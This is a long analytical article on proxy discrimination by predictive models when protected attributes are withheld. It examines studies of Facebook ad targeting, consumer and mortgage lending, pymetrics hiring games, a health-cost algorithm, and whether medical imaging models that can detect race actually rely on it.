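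Žliobaitė concludes that leaving out the attribute is likely to amplify discrimination in most realistic cases. The example does not support a claim that strong. Natives earned 760 more than immigrants on average in the original records, and the blind rule reduces that difference to about 333. A rule that pays only for education would reduce it to 260, so the blind rule keeps some of the prejudice but not all of it. Natives with little schooling lose the most under the blind rule. It recommends about 730 for a native with one year of education, who earned 1,100 in the original records.

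The formula also shows that reconstruction doesn't require a complex model. A linear regression on the 25 clues, which just adds a fixed amount for each clue, would restore 5.1 of the 10 points, compared with 5.6 for the best possible model. With 100 clues it would restore 8.1, compared with 9.3. A flexible model has a larger advantage when the information lies in combinations of inputs, as it did in the imaginary town.

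Some auditors use omitted-variable bias to look for proxies. They fit a regression with and without the attribute and check whether the coefficients on the other inputs shift. Huang and Hooker (2026) say in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that a draft Colorado insurance regulation takes this approach. Huang and Hooker regard a shift as stronger evidence than the fact that the attribute can be recovered from the other inputs.

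But a shift can also be an artefact of the fitting method. Tschantz gives the example of two variables that are identical and predict the outcome perfectly. Ridge regression, a method that penalises large coefficients, gives either variable a coefficient of 1 when it is alone and gives each 0.5 when both are present. An auditor would conclude that whichever variable they started with was a proxy for the other.

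### When the attribute's effect disappears

The formula treats D(X) as given, but a lender or insurer can change it by collecting more data. Prince and Schwarcz distinguish three types of proxy discrimination. In each, a neutral input helps because it carries information about a protected attribute. The types differ in why the attribute predicts the outcome, and so in whether better data would make the attribute unnecessary.

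In causal proxy discrimination, the attribute itself produces the outcome, and no other data can replace it. Prince and Schwarcz give the example of the gene for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness. People with enough repeats of a certain sequence in the gene essentially always develop the disease, and people below a threshold never do, so the gene stays predictive whatever else an insurer knows. An insurer barred from using genetic tests could still learn something about an applicant's risk from family medical history or visits to a support group's website.

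Such proxies can be important and still leave much unknown. The child of a parent with Huntington's disease has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the gene. If an insurer knew only about the parent, its best blind price would be halfway between the price for carriers and the price for everyone else. That would be far too high for the half without the gene and far too low for the half with it. Because p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50 per cent, the gap between the blind and aware prices is, on average, as wide for these customers as any chance of membership could make it.

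Opaque proxy discrimination occurs when a protected attribute predicts the outcome for a reason that nobody can yet measure. Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and insurers have traditionally had no good measure of care. An insurer that may not use sex therefore benefits from inputs that reveal it. This discrimination persists until insurers have better data. They now collect some of that data through telematics, devices that record how a person drives, including how often they brake suddenly. Once an insurer can measure care well enough, information about sex improves its predictions less.

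In indirect proxy discrimination, the model lacks information that can already be measured. Suppose a job requires tall employees, but the hiring data leave out height. A model might use applicants' Netflix viewing to infer their sex, and their sex to infer their height. If the employer records height, or something that predicts height better than sex does, then D(X) falls to zero and sex no longer improves the prediction. Prince and Schwarcz expect this type to become less common as data improve.

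An attribute can belong to all three types at once. Women live longer than men partly because of hormones, partly because of social roles that are hard to measure, and partly because of habits such as smoking. If a life insurer adds data on smoking, this removes one component of D(X) but leaves the others.

Prince and Schwarcz call an attribute "directly predictive" when its effect is causal or opaque, and they reserve their strongest claim for those two types. But the distinction doesn't affect the predictions of a model already in use. A hiring model without height and an insurance model without a measure of care both have a nonzero D(X), so information about sex improves the predictions of both. The types differ in what the organisation could do about it. An employer can measure height today, while an insurer may have to wait for better technology to measure care.

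### Is reconstruction inevitable?

Prince and Schwarcz argue that proxy discrimination by AI is "virtually inevitable" when the law forbids using a directly predictive attribute. Training favours whatever predicts the target, so if the attribute and its obvious proxies are removed, a model uses less obvious ones. They expect models to get better at finding these proxies as data accumulate.

With unlimited records, the mathematics largely supports Prince and Schwarcz's claim that some proxying is inevitable. If D(X) is not zero and the inputs carry some information about the attribute, the best blind model will normally use that information. Prince and Schwarcz count a practice as proxy discrimination if its usefulness derives even partly from its connection with the attribute, so a tiny amount of reliance is enough. A blind model can therefore meet their definition and still predict quite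 differently from an aware one. The model with a single clue relied on group membership but restored only 0.4 of the 10 points.

Real lenders also have limited records. In a linear model with 100 clues, each clue changes the predicted default rate by about 0.4 points. Estimating so many small effects introduces random errors, which grow with the number of inputs and shrink with the number of records. By the standard approximation for ordinary regression, a lender in the example would need about 6,000 records before including the clues improved its predictions for new applicants. If the 100 clues were mixed with 900 irrelevant inputs, it would need about 60,000. A large lender may have that many, since the audit by Coots and colleagues had about 80,000 loans, but a small employer predicting who will quit probably does not.

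Most modern training methods reduce such errors through regularisation, which limits how strongly a model responds to patterns in the data. Its effect on reliance depends on the method. Lasso regression sets many coefficients to exactly zero, so it may discard weak clues and the information they carry about the group. Ridge regression shrinks coefficients but usually keeps them all, so many weak clues can still have a combined effect. Tschantz notes that a ridge model may use a correlated input whether or not the attribute is also available.

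Regularisation is therefore not a reliable safeguard, and its effect tends to weaken over time. Developers usually choose the penalty strength that gives the best predictions on records the model has not seen. With more records, weak patterns are easier to distinguish from chance, so the best penalty is lighter and the model keeps more clues. This supports Prince and Schwarcz's view that proxying increases with the amount of data, provided the extra records contain useful clues.

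Overlap between the clues, which the example excluded, is a more lasting obstacle. If each pair of clues had a correlation of just 0.1 within each group, a linear model with 100 clues would restore about 2.8 of the 10 points, instead of 8.1. Adding more clues of the same kind could never raise this above about 2.9, however many records the lender had.

A blind model does not always fully reconstruct the attributes it was not given. In the lending audit by Coots and colleagues, adding race and gender corrected errors in the blind model's predictions. The blind model may still have partly relied on race or gender, because a partial reconstruction would leave errors in the same directions.

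Better data can also reduce a blind model's reliance on the attribute. Detailed driving records might make a driver's sex easier to infer, but they might also measure care so well that sex no longer helps predict claims. The blind and aware prices would then move closer together, and the blind model would proxy less for sex. Better data would also bring the prices closer together for a causal attribute such as the Huntington's gene, but only because the insurer could identify carriers more accurately.

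## What happened when lending, advertising and hiring systems were kept blind?

Outsiders can rarely run a company's model with and without a protected attribute to measure what difference withholding it makes. A legal settlement made a similar comparison possible for Facebook's advertising system.

### Facebook's audience-matching tool

In the late 2010s Facebook offered advertisers a tool, Lookalike Audiences. An advertiser uploaded a list of people, such as its customers, and the tool found other users who had "common qualities" with them. The National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued Facebook in March 2018 over discrimination in housing advertisements, and the parties settled a year later. For ads about housing, credit and jobs, Facebook introduced a modified tool, Special Ad Audiences, which ignored users' age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school,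 postcode and the "interested in" field of their profiles. It could still match people on their profession, field of study, region and online behaviour.

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave both tools the same lists and compared the results. To test gender, they drew lists of 10,000 people from New York's voter records, varying the share of men from none to all. Each tool used each list to build an audience the size of 1 per cent of the US population. The researchers then ran the same advertisement for Google's search engine to both audiences and used Facebook's statistics to see who received it.

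With an all-female list, women received 96.1 per cent of the old tool's deliveries and 91.2 per cent of the new tool's. With an all-male list, men received more than 99 per cent of the old tool's deliveries and more than 95 per cent of the new tool's. Switching from an all-female to an all-male list therefore raised men's share by about 95 percentage points with the old tool and about 86 with the new one. Removing gender and the other fields reduced this effect by only about a tenth.

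The results for age were similar. Lists of people aged 18 to 24 produced audiences with an average age of 21.9 from both tools, and lists of people over 65 produced averages between 57 and 63.

This is strong evidence that gender could be recovered from the new tool's data and that the tool relied on it. The researchers chose the voters on an all-male list for their gender, so those voters had little else in common except living in New York and being registered to vote. The new tool could reproduce the skew only by using information about gender in its other data. Its audiences also came close to those of the tool that had the gender field.

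But the experiment's conditions strongly favoured reconstruction. The tool had to find people who resembled those on the list, and gender alone determined who could be on it, so D(X) in the formula for the blind–aware gap was as large as the researchers could make it. A lender predicts default, which depends much less on gender. The experiment shows that Facebook's data revealed gender and age well enough for a working system to use them, but a loan model built from the same data might rely little on either.

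Facebook does not report the race of people who see an ad, so the researchers needed another method for race. They uploaded lists of either 10,000 Black or 10,000 white voters from North Carolina. They then used Facebook's estimates of an ad's reach to work out what share of much larger lists of Black and white voters fell within the resulting audiences.

| Voters on the uploaded list | Tool | Black voters included | White voters included |
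|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Lookalike (old) | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black | Special Ad (new) | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White | Lookalike (old) | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White | Special Ad (new) | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In this trial, the new tool was no less skewed than the old one. Given a list of Black voters, it included Black voters at about five times the rate of white voters, compared with just under four times for the old tool. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 fresh lists for each race, the new tool's skew was slightly smaller.

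Race was not among the fields that Facebook agreed to remove. The comparison therefore measures the effect of removing information that correlates with race, such as postcode and school, which an input reviewer would also have removed. Removing it made little difference. The evidence is weaker than for gender because most people in the audiences did not appear in the voter records, and Sapiezynski and colleagues call the result suggestive.

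They also imitated an employer looking for people similar to its current staff. They generated more than 12 million possible Facebook staff e-mail addresses, about 11,000 of which matched real accounts, and gave the list to the new tool. A general job advertisement aimed at the resulting audience went to men 88 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for an audience built from random telephone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 received 48 per cent of the deliveries, compared with 15 per cent for the random audience.

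An employer would have been wrong to trust the new tool to avoid such a skew. But this test is weaker evidence of reliance on protected attributes than the one with voter lists, because Facebook's employees also differ from the public in profession, which the new tool could still consider. It may have found men partly by finding people in similar jobs.

Part of the skew in who saw an ad arose because Facebook's system also estimates how relevant each ad is to each user. Even a perfectly balanced audience would therefore not have guaranteed balanced delivery. The researchers sent different job ads to a single audience, which they had built from the random telephone numbers and expected to be roughly balanced. Women received 72 per cent of the deliveries for supermarket jobs, while men received 66 per cent of those for jobs in artificial intelligence.

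### Gender in consumer lending

Loan records are a harder test of reconstruction because the model predicts repayment instead of resemblance to a chosen group. *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues, 2022) used public records from Home Credit, an international consumer lender, to simulate lending under different laws. Singapore lets lenders collect gender and use it in their models. Canada and the European Union let them collect it, but not use it as an input in individual loan decisions. US law forbids both for the type of loan in the study.

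*How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the study's co-authors, reports that withholding gender increased discrimination against women by nearly 2.8 times and reduced profit by about 0.25 per cent. The researchers measured discrimination by comparing positive predictive value, the share of approved applicants who repay, between men and women. If approved women repay more often than approved men, the lender has probably rejected women it would have accepted if it had judged them as accurately as men.

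The article explains this with a simplified example. Suppose a woman with three years of work experience is as likely to repay as a man with five, and the lender should approve both but refuse a man with three. A blind model must treat everyone with three years' experience alike. Because most past borrowers were men, its estimate for this group is close to the men's repayment rate, so it refuses the woman too. The estimate is the same weighted average as in the formula for blind predictions, with women making up a small share of the people at each level of experience.

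The researchers then trained a second model that predicted applicants' gender from their other data with up to 91 per cent accuracy. When they used the predicted gender in place of the real one, discrimination fell by almost 70 per cent and profit rose by 0.15 per cent. A lender that operates in several countries could train such a model where it can legally collect gender and use the model where it cannot, although it would then be deliberately creating a proxy.

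These results distinguish more clearly than most between whether gender can be recovered from the data and whether a blind model reconstructs it. The data revealed gender well enough for a purpose-built model to predict it, but the blind lending model had not made the same use of them. Predicted gender should add nothing to a perfectly trained lending model, because it is calculated from inputs that model already has. Real training fell short, probably because repayment records carry only a faint signal about gender, whereas the second model learned from records that stated each borrower's gender.

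The 91 per cent figure also needs a baseline. According to INSEAD Knowledge, about 80 per cent of past borrowers in lending data worldwide are men. In records with that balance, a program that always guessed "man" would be right about 80 per cent of the time.

Like the lending audit by Coots and colleagues, the study is evidence that the blind model did not fully infer gender, though it may still have partly relied on it. In both studies, the model rated women too harshly because its inference of their gender was incomplete.

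Kelley and colleagues also raised the share of women in the training data, either by adding women's records or by removing men's, while keeping the model blind. This generally reduced discrimination but cost some profit. In the example, the model would now approve everyone with three years' experience, including the men who should have been refused. How a blind model treats women therefore depends on who is in its training data as well as on which inputs a reviewer approves.

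New York's financial regulator investigated the Goldman Sachs credit card after the 2019 complaint that a husband had received a much larger limit than his wife. According to INSEAD Knowledge, it found no violation of fair-lending law because the company had not used gender to develop its algorithms. That finding concerns the algorithms' inputs, but in the simulation, the lender that never used gender made the most discriminatory decisions.

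*Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) concludes that information about gender "leaks" into a credit model that is not given gender. The study uses SHAP, which divides each prediction into contributions from the individual inputs, and a separate model that tries to infer gender.

Those tools provide better evidence that a protected attribute can be inferred from a model's inputs than that the model relies on it. Even if a lender used income only to judge ability to repay, a second model could infer something about gender from income, and SHAP could show that income affects the credit score.

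### Flexibility without race in mortgage lending

A more complex model can widen the gap between racial groups without inferring anything about race. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted default on US mortgages with both traditional statistical models and machine learning. They distinguished two ways machine learning might affect groups differently. Triangulation is their term for working out an excluded characteristic, such as race, from the other inputs. Flexibility is the ability to fit relationships that a simpler model misses.

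An invented example shows how flexibility alone can widen a gap. Suppose 300 borrowers are divided equally among low, medium and high debt, and their default rates are 2, 4 and 12 per cent respectively, regardless of race. A model that can only fit a straight line predicts 1, 6 and 11 per cent, while a flexible model predicts the true rates.

Suppose Black borrowers make up 30 of the 100 borrowers with low debt, 30 of the 100 with medium debt and 90 of the 100 with high debt, and the rest are white. The straight-line model predicts an average default rate of 8 per cent for Black borrowers and 4 per cent for white borrowers, while the flexible model predicts 8.4 and 3.6 per cent. The gap grows from 4 percentage points to 4.8, even though adding race would not improve the flexible model's predictions.

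We can put a rough ceiling on triangulation by giving race to the simple model and measuring how much its predictions improve. In the example, this closes only about a tenth of the gap in squared error between the simple model and the flexible one, and flexibility accounts for the rest. Even a tenth is too much to attribute to race, because race has no bearing on default among people with the same debt. Race helps the straight-line model only by partly making up for the curve that the line misses.

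Adding race improves the simple model's predictions but not the flexible model's. An auditor could conclude that the flexible model has reconstructed race from other variables, when it has only learned the true relationship between debt and default.

In the mortgage data, Fuster and colleagues found that machine learning increased disparities in interest rates, mainly because the models were more flexible. In their summary on the economics website VoxEU, they also say that flexibility mattered more than the models' ability to infer, from other data, information that lenders may not use. These results support critics who say that removing race from a complex model does not protect minority borrowers, but they count against the usual explanation that the model has worked out each borrower's race. If flexibility is the main cause, removing more racial proxies will not remove most of the added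 disparity.

Machine learning also increased disadvantaged groups' access to mortgages, even as it made interest rates more unequal among approved borrowers. Both can happen because a more accurate model can identify reliable applicants whom a cruder one would have rejected, and can also set rates that follow each borrower's risk more closely. Whether such a model makes lending fairer depends partly on whether being refused a loan matters more than paying a higher rate.

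The balance between flexibility and triangulation may differ elsewhere. A lender that also has purchase histories and records of online behaviour gives its model more data it can use to infer race. Facebook's tool had this kind of data, and it reproduced racial skews without the obvious proxies.

Simple scores can also treat groups differently because they contain too little information. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used US credit score, predicted default among mortgage applicants. Rejected applicants had no mortgage to default on, so the researchers checked whether they defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. Measured by AUC, the score performed 7 to 9 per cent worse for minority or low-income applicants than for others.

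An imprecise score makes reliable and unreliable borrowers look more alike, so the lender treats reliable borrowers in the affected group as riskier than they are. This can happen even if the model doesn't infer race. Removing inputs would usually make the score even less precise, while adding some might help. If a proxy caused the disparity, the lender would need to remove inputs instead.

### Hiring tests based on games

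Hiring models often learn from a company's existing staff, a task similar to that of Facebook's tool. According to INSEAD Knowledge, Amazon trained a model on the résumés of its mostly male workforce and found that it discriminated against women even after the company removed names and gender. Amazon discovered this before using the model on real applicants. Résumés contain many clues to gender and race, so the same problem could affect the language models that now read them.

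The hiring company pymetrics used data with no such obvious clues. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as planning ability, trust and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a job, pymetrics used the gameplay of at least 50 current employees as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5.

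*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The researchers had full independence in their analysis, and pymetrics could not veto the results.

Under the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, a test has an adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The second rate is 90 per cent of the first, so the company's models passed, as they had in its own earlier analysis.

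Despite that reassuring average, about 11 per cent of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants had an adverse impact on them, after a correction for the number of tests. These positions received about 26 per cent of all applications from Black candidates. For Asian applicants, about 5 per cent of positions had an adverse impact, and those positions received about 15 per cent of all applications from Asian candidates. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most successful group for those jobs, about 11,500 more applications from Black candidates and 29,300 more from Asian candidates would have succeeded.

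The disparities arose even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. In an earlier study that the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. A constraint that holds in the training data can still fail among later applicants, who may play the games differently from the people in the company's database. The company's aggregate figures would not have revealed such failures at particular employers.

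Bommasani and colleagues found unequal outcomes and connected them with earlier work on proxy discrimination, but these findings do not show that the models used race. The researchers did not measure how well gameplay predicts race or compare the models with versions that were given race. The evidence therefore supports none of the three claims about recoverability, reliance or reconstruction.

The training method could lead a model to rely on race. If an employer's current staff are mostly white and the random profiles are more mixed, race helps to distinguish the positive examples from the negative ones. Any trace of race in the gameplay would then be useful to the model, much as traces of gender were useful to Facebook's tool. But groups might also perform differently for unrelated reasons, such as how familiar applicants are with computer games. The records could have helped to separate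 these explanations, since they combined gameplay with self-reported race for about 40 per cent of applicants. The researchers' access to them ended in December 2025.

Experiments with fictitious applicants can isolate the effect of race more directly. Bommasani and colleagues discuss one that sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and detected discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7 per cent of positions. The fictitious applicants had equally attractive qualifications, so a difference in responses could be attributed to the name. The 7 per cent figure is not comparable with the 11 per cent at pymetrics, where applicants may have differed in many ways and the researchers had no independent measure of how well any of them would have done the job.

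If a shared supplier's models rely on a proxy, the proxy's effect can spread across many employers. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days. Among people who applied for ten positions, the models rejected 4 per cent every time, more than independent decisions would have produced. An applicant whose style of play led one model to mark them down could therefore expect other models to do the same, whether or not the reason was related to race.

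### Predicting cost instead of need

Sometimes the problem is what a model is trained to predict, and a search for racial proxies among its inputs will miss it. Swisher cites a widely used health-care algorithm that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined in *Science* in 2019. It gave Black patients lower risk scores because it used past spending on care as a proxy for how much care patients needed.

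Suppose two groups of patients are equally ill, but the health system spends $10,000 a year on each member of the first group and $8,000 on each member of the second, which has more trouble getting treatment. If those amounts stay the same, a model can predict next year's spending perfectly from this year's, and it will rank the second group as less in need of help. It can do this using each patient's spending history, without inferring anyone's race.

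Adding race would not correct the ranking. A model given race would still predict $8,000 for the second group, because the system will spend that much on them. If the inputs were less informative and a blind model predicted $9,000 for everyone, adding race would introduce a gap between the groups. In the Home Credit simulation, by contrast, adding gender made the decisions fairer, because the target was repayment and the blind model was misestimating women's ability to repay.

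The remedy is to predict something closer to illness than future spending. Reviewing the inputs would not have prompted that change, because a reviewer would have judged past spending relevant to future spending. In 2024 the US health department extended its non-discrimination rules to software that supports decisions about patients' care, but according to Swisher it declined to address proxy discrimination explicitly.

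## Do medical image models that can detect race rely on it?

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) found that computers can easily identify a patient's race from medical images, which radiologists had widely assumed was almost impossible. Reviewing a model's inputs one by one would not reveal this ability, because a model that reads X-rays receives the brightness of thousands of pixels, and no single pixel has an obvious link to race.

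### Race in X-rays and other scans

They trained standard image-recognition networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans alone. The chest X-rays came from three large collections covering about 209,000 patients. The AUC for identifying Black patients was between 0.94 and 0.99, and it was about 0.96 or above when they tested a network on another hospital's X-rays. The table compares predictions from scans with predictions from other facts that might have explained the result.

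| Basis for predicting race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest CT scan | 0.87–0.96 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.57–0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

Disease could not explain the result, because the networks did just as well on patients whose X-rays showed no disease. Removing the brightest parts of the image, where bone appears, left the AUC at 0.94 or higher. This suggests the networks did not need differences in bone density, though some bone may have remained visible. Networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital site also worked, which counts against differences in equipment as the explanation.

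The signal had no clear location in the image. In most cases, one-ninth of an X-ray was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole. Shrinking the X-rays to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the networks did better than chance. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. When the researchers filtered out everything except fine texture, the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the result was an X-ray, but the networks still predicted race well.

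*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared a network with three radiologists who had more than ten years' experience. The radiologists judged patients' sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays, and a simple classifier that used the network's internal features did better. The comparison favoured the classifier, because the researchers trained it for this task and gave the radiologists no practice.

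In other scans, race is harder to predict or the source of the signal is better understood. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart. Their predictions of race were less accurate, did not carry over well to another institution, and seemed to depend on known medical differences between the groups of patients. Race was easy to predict from magnetic resonance images of the heart, and *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) traced much of the signal to fat under the skin and to image artefacts. Predictions stayed accurate after researchers removed the heart from the images, but cropping the images tightly around the heart made them less accurate.

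Gichoya and colleagues also wrote that models that can detect race "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes" for different racial groups. Their experiments did not show this, and they acknowledged that they had not established any new disparities. They based the claim on earlier studies such as *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which found that chest X-ray models disproportionately labelled ill patients from under-served groups as healthy. A model might make such errors because it relies on race, or because the groups differ in age or in how their illnesses appear on a scan.

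### Encoding without reliance

An image-recognition network converts a scan into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Its final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give a score for each disease. Researchers can test whether the representation encodes race by probing the network, which means training a new final layer to predict race while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Gichoya and colleagues probed a disease-detection network, found that the new layer could predict race, and warned that such networks might be using race in their diagnoses.

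*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) explained why a model that encodes race does not necessarily use it to diagnose disease. Suppose a model represents each image with only two numbers, s + r and s − r, where s measures signs of disease and r is 1 for Black patients and −1 for white patients. A disease layer that adds the two numbers gets 2s, so its diagnosis does not depend on race, even though a probe could subtract the second number from the first to get 2r and identify race perfectly.

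Glocker and colleagues then ran the probe on networks that could not have learned to use race in diagnosis. On a network trained only on ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs, the probe identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, the same as on a network trained to detect disease in chest X-rays. The AUC was 0.79 for a network trained on white patients alone and 0.67 for an untrained network with random weights. A successful probe therefore shows mainly that the network's calculations preserved information about race in the image.

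To look for signs that the disease network relied on race, the researchers checked whether gaps in its error rates between racial groups persisted among comparable patients. On X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford collection, the network wrongly labelled 23 per cent of ill Black patients as having no disease, compared with 20 per cent of ill white patients. Black patients in the collection were several years younger on average. When the researchers resampled the test data to balance race, age and the frequency of disease, both rates were 20 per cent. But a gap remained for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The network missed it in 28 per cent of the Black patients and 22 per cent of the white patients who had it.

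They also trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. It identified race far better than the probe, with an average AUC about 0.17 higher, but was no better at detecting disease. In this network, the features that best separated racial groups were mostly different from those that separated ill patients from healthy ones. The researchers found no strong evidence that the disease networks used race, but their statistical tests found that effusion scores were distributed differently for Black patients. They also warned that their methods could miss weak relationships.

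The similarity between the disease network and the ImageNet network shows that training on disease did not make race easier to read from the representation. The final layer could still use whatever information about race was already there. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) therefore goes too far in taking the similarity as a sign that diagnostic models learned racial shortcuts to a minor degree, if at all. A shortcut is a correlation in the training data that helps prediction there but has no sound clinical basis.

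### Changing what a network encodes

A stronger test is to change how much information about an attribute a network encodes and measure the effect on its diagnoses. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues did this for age in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023). They added a second output layer that predicted age, then adjusted the training to either strengthen or suppress information about age in the representation the two layers shared. They trained 125 networks this way to detect pleural effusion, and measured how much each network's error rates varied with patients' ages.

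If a network's unequal errors come from relying on age, they should shrink as it encodes less about age. They tended to, but the relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.22 between the strength of encoding and unequal performance. The correlation rose to 0.67 when the researchers removed records so that patients with effusion were about 11 years older, on average, than those without it. When they instead removed records to make the two groups' ages similar, the correlation was no longer statistically significant.

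The researchers found a similar pattern for race in networks that detected an enlarged heart. The more strongly a network encoded race, the more its error rates differed between Black and white patients, with a correlation of 0.47. Some of the fairer networks were as accurate as the original. These results are better evidence of reliance than a successful probe, because the researchers changed the encoding themselves. But suppressing race during training may also suppress medical features that correlate with race. The test can detect a shortcut but doesn't measure the size of its effect.

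The same method also produced a counterexample. In a collection of skin images, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than patients with other conditions. The networks encoded age strongly and often missed acne in older people, but changing how strongly they encoded age did not systematically change this inequality between age groups. The networks may have missed these cases because the training data held too few examples of acne in older patients, or because acne looks different at that age.

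*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to 3,456 networks trained on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of X-rays from a Boston hospital. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in networks trained to recognise X-rays with no disease, and 0.71 for race in networks trained to detect effusion. Yang and colleagues concluded that medical image models do use demographic shortcuts. These correlations support that conclusion less strongly than the experiments by Brown and colleagues do, because a difference in training settings could affect both the encoding and the gaps.

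Yang and colleagues also tested ways to correct the gaps. Ordinary networks missed an enlarged heart at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Some methods closed this gap with little loss of accuracy. One, adversarial training, penalises a network if another model can predict a patient's group from the network's representation. Its success suggests that the original network relied on information about age. Another method succeeded by changing how much weight each group received in training, so a correction can also work without hiding the attribute.

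These improvements often disappeared at other hospitals. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of disease and attribute. In five, networks that were fairer on the Boston data tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere. Choosing the network that encoded the least about an attribute gave smaller gaps at new hospitals, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. For race, however, this finding comes from only one outside dataset, CheXpert, because the other four did not record race.

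### Pathology slides and foundation models

Models can also predict demographic attributes from microscope slides of tissue. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, analysed 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients of a New York health system. The average AUC across the organs tested was 0.83 for sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for race. For race, it ranged from 0.53 for the pancreas, which is close to chance, to 0.79 for skin. Comparing only patients with similar diagnoses lowered the figures slightly. Chen and colleagues state that these results do not show that any diagnostic model uses the information.

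Much of the new work on reliance concerns foundation models, large networks trained on huge collections of images and then adapted to particular tasks. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, used six of them on about 230,000 X-rays from the Boston collection. For each of 24 patient characteristics, they removed the part of the representation that a linear formula could predict from that characteristic. They then retrained the final layer and measured how much worse it detected ten findings, such as effusion.

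| Characteristic | AUC for predicting it from the representation | Average loss of AUC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

A characteristic mattered most when it correlated with the finding, and this correlation explained about half the variation in the losses. How easily the characteristic could be read from the representation explained almost no further variation. The result fits the formula for blind and aware predictions, in which an attribute matters only if it helps to predict the outcome.

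Performance fell only slightly when race information was removed, which is good evidence that these models did not need it to detect disease accurately. It is weaker evidence that their original diagnoses were independent of race, because a retrained layer can recover some of the removed information from other features. The method also removes only linear information, and a small neural network could still identify race from what remained, with an AUC of 0.91.

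Kim and colleagues also found that removing race barely changed the gap in AUC between racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070. But AUC within a group measures only how well a model ranks patients in that group. Suppose a model subtracted five points from the disease score of every Black patient. Their ranking relative to one another would stay the same, and so would their AUC, but more of those who were ill would fall below the cut-off for a diagnosis. Removing race could correct that harm without narrowing the gap in AUC.

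The choice of measure may explain why two studies reached different results for age. Kim and colleagues removed age together with two heart conditions and saw no consistent change in the AUC gaps between age groups. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, removed demographic information from chest X-ray representations and found that age gaps in underdiagnosis narrowed. Underdiagnosis depends on where scores fall relative to a cut-off, so it can reveal a shift in a group's scores that AUC within the group misses.

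Removing information about an attribute can also lower accuracy by removing signs of disease. Glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, becomes more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing alter the same part of the eye. If a model detects glaucoma less well without information about age, it may have been treating older eyes as diseased, or it may have lost genuine signs of glaucoma. Ritvij Sharma's *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) separated these explanations by pairing each ill patient with a healthy one of similar age. Age then cannot help a model tell which patient in a pair is ill, but genuine signs of glaucoma still can.

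Ritvij Sharma tested whether medical image models rely on age and sex, but did not test race. In one set of eye photographs, removing age and sex lowered the AUC for glaucoma by 0.03 to 0.09, depending on the model. The loss disappeared in the 79 matched pairs, which suggests that the models had been using age as a shortcut. The model with the largest loss encoded age the least. Sharma found no sign of genuine overlap in any of the 12 combinations of model and disease, some of which used chest X-rays, though the test could miss effects smaller than about 0.005.

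Adapting a model to its task can strengthen a shortcut even when accuracy barely changes. When Ritvij Sharma trained part of one model further on the same eye photographs, its AUC for glaucoma stayed at about 0.83, but the correlation between age and the glaucoma score among healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. Kim and colleagues changed only the final layer of their foundation models, so their reassuring result for race may not hold for models that hospitals adapt more extensively.

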